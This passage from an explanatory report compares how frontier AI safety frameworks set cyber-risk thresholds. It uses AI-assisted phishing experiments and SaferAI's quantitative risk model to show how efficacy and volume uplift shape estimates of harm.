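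| OpenAI, 2025 ("High") | Removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Perhaps, as part of a larger automated attack |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Full automation of simple attacks, or amateurs carrying out severe ones | Only if AI automates the whole attack |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A drastic cost reduction for simple attacks, or a tenfold one for high-impact attacks | Possibly, if the whole attack becomes much cheaper |
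| Google, September 2025 and April 2026 | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Only if the resulting harm is severe |
| Meta, 2025 | Uniquely enabling a catastrophic scenario | Unlikely, since people can already do it |
| Meta, 2026 | Substantially contributing to a catastrophic scenario | More easily, if the scenario involves scams |

The answers in the last column are interpretations, because the wording leaves a lot of room for judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body, acknowledges that cyber thresholds can be difficult to set and evaluate.

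### Is phishing harmful enough to count?

Even a model that made phishing very cheap might not reach the level of harm these policies address. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FBI's total for losses from all internet crime in 2025 was $20.9 billion, only some of it from phishing, and that total would have to grow almost tenfold to reach $200 billion. OpenAI also requires that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, and many small thefts spread over a year don't fit that requirement well.

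OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, sets a lower threshold. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. At the FBI's average of about $1,127 per phishing complaint, it would take nearly 900,000 victims to reach $1 billion. A regulator could count a campaign of that size as one incident or as 900,000. OpenAI also puts help with known attack methods in the lowest of its three cyber tiers, and its examples of harmful manipulation cover influence operations and elections, not fraud.

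Google's policy has a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of an interaction. A long romance scam might qualify, but a single email would not. Google calls this level exploratory, and it too requires harm at severe scale.

In late 2026, ordinary phishing would probably not trigger the OpenAI or Google thresholds by itself, but it could count as one step in a larger attack. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions successful social engineering as something a model may need to carry out a long cyberattack without human direction. The companies can also act against phishing under their other rules, and OpenAI says its wider safety work covers harms below the severe level.

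### One experiment under two thresholds

The university field experiment shows how much a threshold's wording could matter if phishing did count. An evaluator might call AI dangerous if its emails get more clicks than the baseline, or if it makes each email at least ten times cheaper, the figure Google DeepMind used for high-impact attacks in 2025.

| Baseline | More clicks? | At least ten times cheaper per email? |
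|---|---|---|
| Emails tailored by an expert | No: 10% against 24% | Yes: 3 cents against about $4 |
| Generic emails to comparable people | Yes: 10% against 6% | No: 3 cents against almost nothing |

Changing the baseline reverses both results. A developer that reported only "below the threshold" would leave out the most important part of the finding.

Under OpenAI's 2023 draft, the software would probably have rated "medium" on both time and clicks, if writing the lure counted as a key task. It saved all the working time per email, far more than half. Its emails also got about twice as many clicks as the generic email written by humans, one possible stand-in for typical human writing.

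Whether the software reaches the cost threshold also depends on what the evaluator divides the cost by. The next table gives the ratio of the expert's cost to the software's, so a value of 10 or more reaches the threshold. The last column includes an assumed ten minutes of human follow-up work for every click.

| Value of an hour | Per email | Per click | Per click, with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
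| $34.55 | 134 | 56 | 3.7 |
| $5.47 | 21 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| $2.25 | 9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The software reaches the tenfold threshold in three of the nine cases. The per-email figures overstate the saving because they leave out the software's lower click rate. The last column comes closest to what Google DeepMind calls an "overall" reduction, and in that column the software misses the threshold at every wage. At the US wage, it would reach the threshold only if follow-up took less than about two minutes and 40 seconds per click.

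### New abilities and cheaper old ones

The main argument for a threshold based on success or ability is that it is easier to tie to a new danger. If a model can break into systems that almost nobody could break into before, defenders face attacks they have not dealt with. OpenAI justifies its "Critical" level by arguing that novel operations are the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. An ability threshold also stays the same when wages or AI prices change.

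AI can help attackers a great deal before it can replace or outperform them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework's "High" level on these grounds, warning that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates cyberattacks. In phishing, AI could let an attacker send a hundred times as many tailored emails and still not meet a threshold that required it to beat an expert's click rate.

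Success is also harder to measure precisely than time, because a good comparison of click rates can take hundreds of recipients, and researchers have to deceive them. Researchers can time the work without deceiving anyone, and timing it for just four targets was enough to reveal a large saving in the 2024 experiment.

Time and cost are difficult measures to use because ordinary software reduces them too. Mail-merge programs made it much faster to put names into thousands of letters, as search engines did for finding out where somebody works. In the search of Enron's emails for passwords, conventional software was at least 20 times cheaper than AI per password found. If a threshold were based only on savings over manual work, that software would reach it before the AI did.

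Using the best non-AI tool as the baseline would solve much of this problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues allow for such comparisons. That baseline would not account for changing prices, however. In the university experiment, the software cut the cost per email by a factor of 9 for an attacker whose time was worth $2.25 an hour. If computing and searches became 20% cheaper, the software would exceed the tenfold threshold without any improvement in the model. A developer that tested models only before release would miss this change.

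A threshold based on cost per successful attack would be harder to reach with a tool that writes useless emails quickly, because failures raise the cost of each success. But evaluators would need data on what happens after a recipient clicks, which neither the 2024 experiment nor the university one collected.

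## A risk model that separates efficacy from volume

A threshold for clicks or cost covers one part of an attack, but harm depends on the whole attack. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, a group led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate the harm itself. Their risk model separates the success of each attack from the number of attacks, so it can represent an AI tool that writes worse phishing emails than an expert but far more of them.

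### Four factors multiplied

The risk model estimates the damage, in dollars, that one type of attack causes in a year:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The most detailed example is ransomware attacks without AI on small and medium-sized firms. It assumes 10 gangs that each attempt 200 attacks a year, a 6.4% chance of success per attack and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million in damage a year, and doubling any one factor doubles the total.

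The 6.4% is also a product. A gang has to complete nine steps that can fail, such as getting into the network and spreading through it. Each step's probability of success assumes that the gang has completed the previous step.

The group built nine scenarios. In the phishing scenario, an amateur works alone, with several days and at most $1,000 to spend. The amateur researches people at a small firm or regional bank, gets into an inbox by phishing, and changes the payment details on a genuine invoice. In one of the real cases that inspired the scenario, a man redirected $470,000 of invoices by impersonating a construction worker.

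Volume uplift covers the first two factors together, and efficacy uplift covers the third. Murray and colleagues add target uplift, the extent to which AI lets attackers move on to larger, richer and perhaps better-defended victims. They give no formula for it, but they looked for it by comparing scenarios with small and large targets. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware and mixed signs for attacks on infrastructure. The phishing scenario has no version with a larger target, so it cannot show whether AI would help an amateur defraud a big bank.

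### Combining estimates by random sampling

Nobody has measured most of these factors, so the group asked for estimates. Nine cybersecurity experts, of 43 invited, estimated the factors in the small-firm ransomware scenario for AI systems that could solve increasingly difficult hacking tasks. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their disagreements in a workshop and estimated again. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's later post about the project, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

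For the other eight scenarios, including phishing, the group used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different specialties, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

A program turns the estimates into a range of possible damage. It picks one estimator at random, draws a value for every factor from that estimator's ranges, and multiplies the values. For the AI-simulated ransomware estimates, it did this 100,000 times. Since each round uses a single estimator, the program never combines one person's high number of attackers with another's low probability of success.

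With the AI of late 2025, the most likely values for the nine ransomware steps multiply to about 11%. But when the program sampled the whole chain, the most common result was only 1.6%, because a low draw on any one step pulls down the product. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.4% to 15%. For annual damage, the middle 90% ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion.

The uplift ratios compare averages, which depend on the whole range and not just on the best guess. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the average is:

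(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline estimate ranges from 1 to 100 attempts, with 10 most likely, the average is 23.5. If an estimator thinks AI raises the most likely number to 12 but narrows the range to between 5 and 25, the average drops to 13. Volume then appears to fall by almost half, although the estimator expected it to rise. Murray and colleagues think this effect partly explains why AI seems to reduce the risk in two of their scenarios.

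### Phishing had the largest increase

With the AI of late 2025, phishing by amateurs had the largest estimated increase in total harm of the nine scenarios. Phishing and data theft had the two largest increases in volume, and phishing's probability of success also rose. The AI-simulated experts explained that AI could already help personalise emails and gather information about the recipients.

Murray and colleagues show these increases as bars in charts without giving figures, and they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. SaferAI has said it will publish all nine risk models in full.

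The estimated rise in success is relative to an amateur's own emails, so it does not contradict the university field experiment, in which AI-tailored emails got fewer clicks than an expert's but more than generic ones. An amateur's emails would probably fall somewhere between the generic emails and the expert's.

The amateur's small budget also makes a large increase in volume plausible. Someone working at the expert's pace of seven minutes per email could write about 200 tailored emails in three eight-hour days. The university software could write 5,760 in three days if it ran continuously, for about $170. But the amateur would still have to search each hijacked inbox and alter an invoice.

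### Attempts per attacker

The number of attempts per attacker was not the factor that changed most in any of the nine scenarios. The AI-simulated experts reasoned that more attacks raise the risk of police detection, and that attackers lack the infrastructure to run them. Human experts had similar doubts about ransomware gangs. They thought AI could speed up the slow technical work, but wondered whether a gang would risk attacking much more often.

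The risk model splits volume into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, so volume can contribute more to the increase in risk than success does, even if success is the largest single factor. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers, doubles the attempts each one makes and triples the probability of success, the volume of attacks rises fourfold while success per attempt rises threefold.

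The finding also depends on what counts as an attempt. Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign, which may reach thousands of people, from an attack on one of them. If each email has a 0.2% chance of producing a victim, a campaign of 50 emails has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one, and a campaign of 500 has a 63% chance. An attacker who uses AI to send 500 emails instead of 50 makes ten times as many attempts if each email counts as one. If each campaign counts as one, the number of attempts stays the same but the probability of success rises 6.6-fold, so the time saved on writing is measured as efficacy.

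### Dividing the change between the factors

The group used Shapley values to work out how much each factor contributed to the joint result. This method changes the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds.

With a product, the order matters. If AI doubles the success rate and multiplies volume by ten, harm rises from 1 to 20. Doubling the success rate first adds 1, while doubling it last adds 10. Logarithms remove this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Doubling the success rate then always adds ln 2, and each factor's share is:

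share = ln(gain in the factor) / sum of the absolute values of ln(gain) for all factors

Here ln 2 is 0.69 and ln 10 is 2.30, so success accounts for 23% of the change and volume for 77%. A factor that falls has a negative share, and the absolute values of the shares always add up to 100%.

The same method works for the university experiment, with the expert's emails as the baseline:

| Factor | With AI, compared with the expert | Logarithm | Share of total change |
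|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per email | × 0.41 | −0.88 | −28% |
| Emails per hour | × 9.3 | +2.23 | +72% |

About 28% of the total change is a loss in success and 72% is a gain in speed. Speed accounts for more than all of the increase in clicks per hour, not just 72% of it, because clicks per hour rose 3.9-fold despite the lower success rate. Given the confidence interval for the relative success rate (0.30 to 0.62), the loss could be from 18% to 35% of the total change.

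The speed figure is for one processor, and other ways of measuring volume give very different shares:

| Measure of volume | Change in volume | Change in clicks | Share due to lower success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails per hour, one processor | × 9.3 | × 3.9 | 28% |
| Emails per hour, ten processors | × 93 | × 39 | 16% |
| Emails per dollar, at the US wage | × 134 | × 56 | 15% |
| Emails to a fixed list of people | × 1 | × 0.41 | 100% |

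The last row is for an attacker who would have written to everyone on the list anyway.

None of the rows includes new attackers or the damage per success. They also measure success only by clicks, whereas the probability of success in the risk model covers the whole attack. If the expert's emails also made people more willing to enter a password, the click rates would understate how much an attacker's success rate falls after switching to AI.

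### Estimating from one factor alone

The university figures also show how far off a forecast can be if it uses only one factor. In a 40-hour week, the expert could tailor 343 emails and get 83 clicks. One processor could write 3,200 emails in the same time. The table compares the likely result with two forecasts, one based only on the drop in click rate from 24.2% to 10%, and the other based only on writing becoming 9.3 times as fast.

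| | At least 3,200 targets | Only 343 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, by hand | 83 | 83 |
| Clicks, with AI | 320 | 34 |
| Forecast from click rates alone | 34 | 34 |
| Forecast from time saved alone | 774 | 774 |

With plenty of targets, the forecaster who uses click rates concludes that AI makes phishing less dangerous, although the number of clicks almost quadruples. The forecaster who uses time saved correctly predicts a large increase but overestimates the number of clicks by a factor of 2.4. With only 343 targets, the forecast from click rates is correct and the one from time saved is more than 20 times too high.

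A forecaster who used only the click rates from the 2024 experiment would have predicted almost no change from AI with human checks, although it cut working time by a factor of 12.5. If hand-tailored emails got the same click rate as the expert's shared email, success per attempt would account for only about 1% of the total change by the logarithmic method.

### Hacking tests as a guide to phishing

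The estimates of AI's effect are based on two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws. Neither includes researching a person or writing a persuasive email. Murray and colleagues chose them partly because they found no suitable test of social engineering, and they list this gap as a limitation.

The estimated phishing risk can rise because an AI has become better at finding software flaws, even if its emails are no better. The human experts discussed a similar problem with ransom negotiation in their workshop. Older models that were good at coding tended to be good at other things too, but newer training methods can produce a model that is very strong in technical subjects and not much better at writing.

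More suitable tests are starting to appear, such as the longer tasks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built to simulate the many steps of a fraud. Field data could help measure volume. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests watching for changes in the labour market of fraud operations, which might show whether AI is replacing scam workers. SaferAI says it is adding other evidence to its risk models, including simulated networks and records of incidents.

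The AI-simulated experts introduce another bias. On the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. If the same was true for phishing, the risk model understates volume uplift relative to human estimates. For example, if the efficacy uplift is 2 and human experts would have put the volume uplift at 10 instead of the simulated 3, volume's share of the change rises from 61% to 77%.

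But we can't assume that the humans were right. They also disagreed with each other most about quantities, and one gave a number that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. For phishing, there are no human estimates to compare with.

### Steps that are slow but never fail

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the likelihood of each step, and less on its cost, than Google DeepMind's researchers did. They argue that likelihood can also identify bottlenecks and may apply to more kinds of risk.

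In phishing, a step can be slow without being likely to fail. In the 2024 experiment, looking up each person by hand took 23 of the 34 minutes per email. Almost anyone can eventually find something about a university researcher, so that step's probability of success is close to 100%. If AI cuts the 23 minutes to zero, the probability barely changes. The time saved has to enter the risk model as more attackers or more attempts, and the estimators have to guess how many.

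In several scenarios, the group set the probability of successfully researching the target to 100%. The model then counts better research as a higher probability of success in later steps, and a complete failure to research the target as fewer attempts. This is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same benefit twice, but it means one improvement in AI can affect both efficacy and volume.

### New attackers and busier ones

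A volume uplift of 10 could mean ten times as many attackers, or the same attackers working ten times as fast. The risk model estimates the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately, then multiplies them. The two estimates need different evidence. The experiment in which novices built phishing pages helps estimate the number of attackers, while time per message mainly helps estimate how many attempts each attacker can make.

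New attackers can also distort the efficacy uplift. In this invented example, everyone makes 10 attempts:

| | Attackers | Attempts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced attackers, without AI | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Experienced attackers, with AI | 100 | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |
| New attackers, with AI | 400 | 4,000 | 4% | 160 |
| Everyone, with AI | 500 | 5,000 | 5.6% | 280 |

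Every experienced attacker has become more successful, but the average success rate has fallen from 10% to 5.6%. The efficacy uplift is therefore 0.56, which makes it look as if AI made attacks worse. Field data that mixed the two groups would be misleading in the same way, so the success rate can fall even if AI helps everybody who uses it.

### When the factors affect each other

The risk model treats its factors as independent, and critics have objected to this. In the comments on SaferAI's post, Fabien argued that the number of attacks could rise sharply once an attack became very profitable, and that defenders would respond if their losses grew. Fabien would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect, so that the experts can take such reactions into account.

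The profit estimates from the 2024 experiment suggest that the first effect could be sudden. At the US wage, tailoring emails by hand paid worse than an ordinary job, while using the automated tool paid much better. Automation might therefore attract people who wouldn't phish by hand for the money. Saving time on each attempt could increase the number of attackers as well as the number of attempts each one makes, and multiplying separate estimates would miss this connection.

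SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a single overall estimate would not show where the risk comes from. It accepted that its risk models are too static and called this "probably the biggest drawback for now". It could model the links between factors, but then experts would also have to estimate the strength of each link. It would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the overall ones to correct the detailed ones, but has not had the time or money.

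Fabien's approach would not separate efficacy from volume, so the detailed risk model is more useful for that purpose, even if its total is less accurate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, also uses a network of linked probabilities and includes a phishing case study.

### Checking against real losses

SaferAI has not yet compared its results with data on real incidents. The methodology paper suggests a simple check. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, something in the model needs correcting.

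In an early version of that check, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* that the FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, although one might have expected far more after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is consistent with the SaferAI estimates, which are for the much stronger AI of late 2025 and assume that earlier systems gave attackers little help.

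Business email compromise is the closest match to the phishing scenario in the FBI's data. Even a large increase in attacks by amateurs could be hard to detect there. If amateurs caused 1% of those losses and AI multiplied the amount they caused by ten, the total would rise by only 9%, and a change of that size could easily have other causes.
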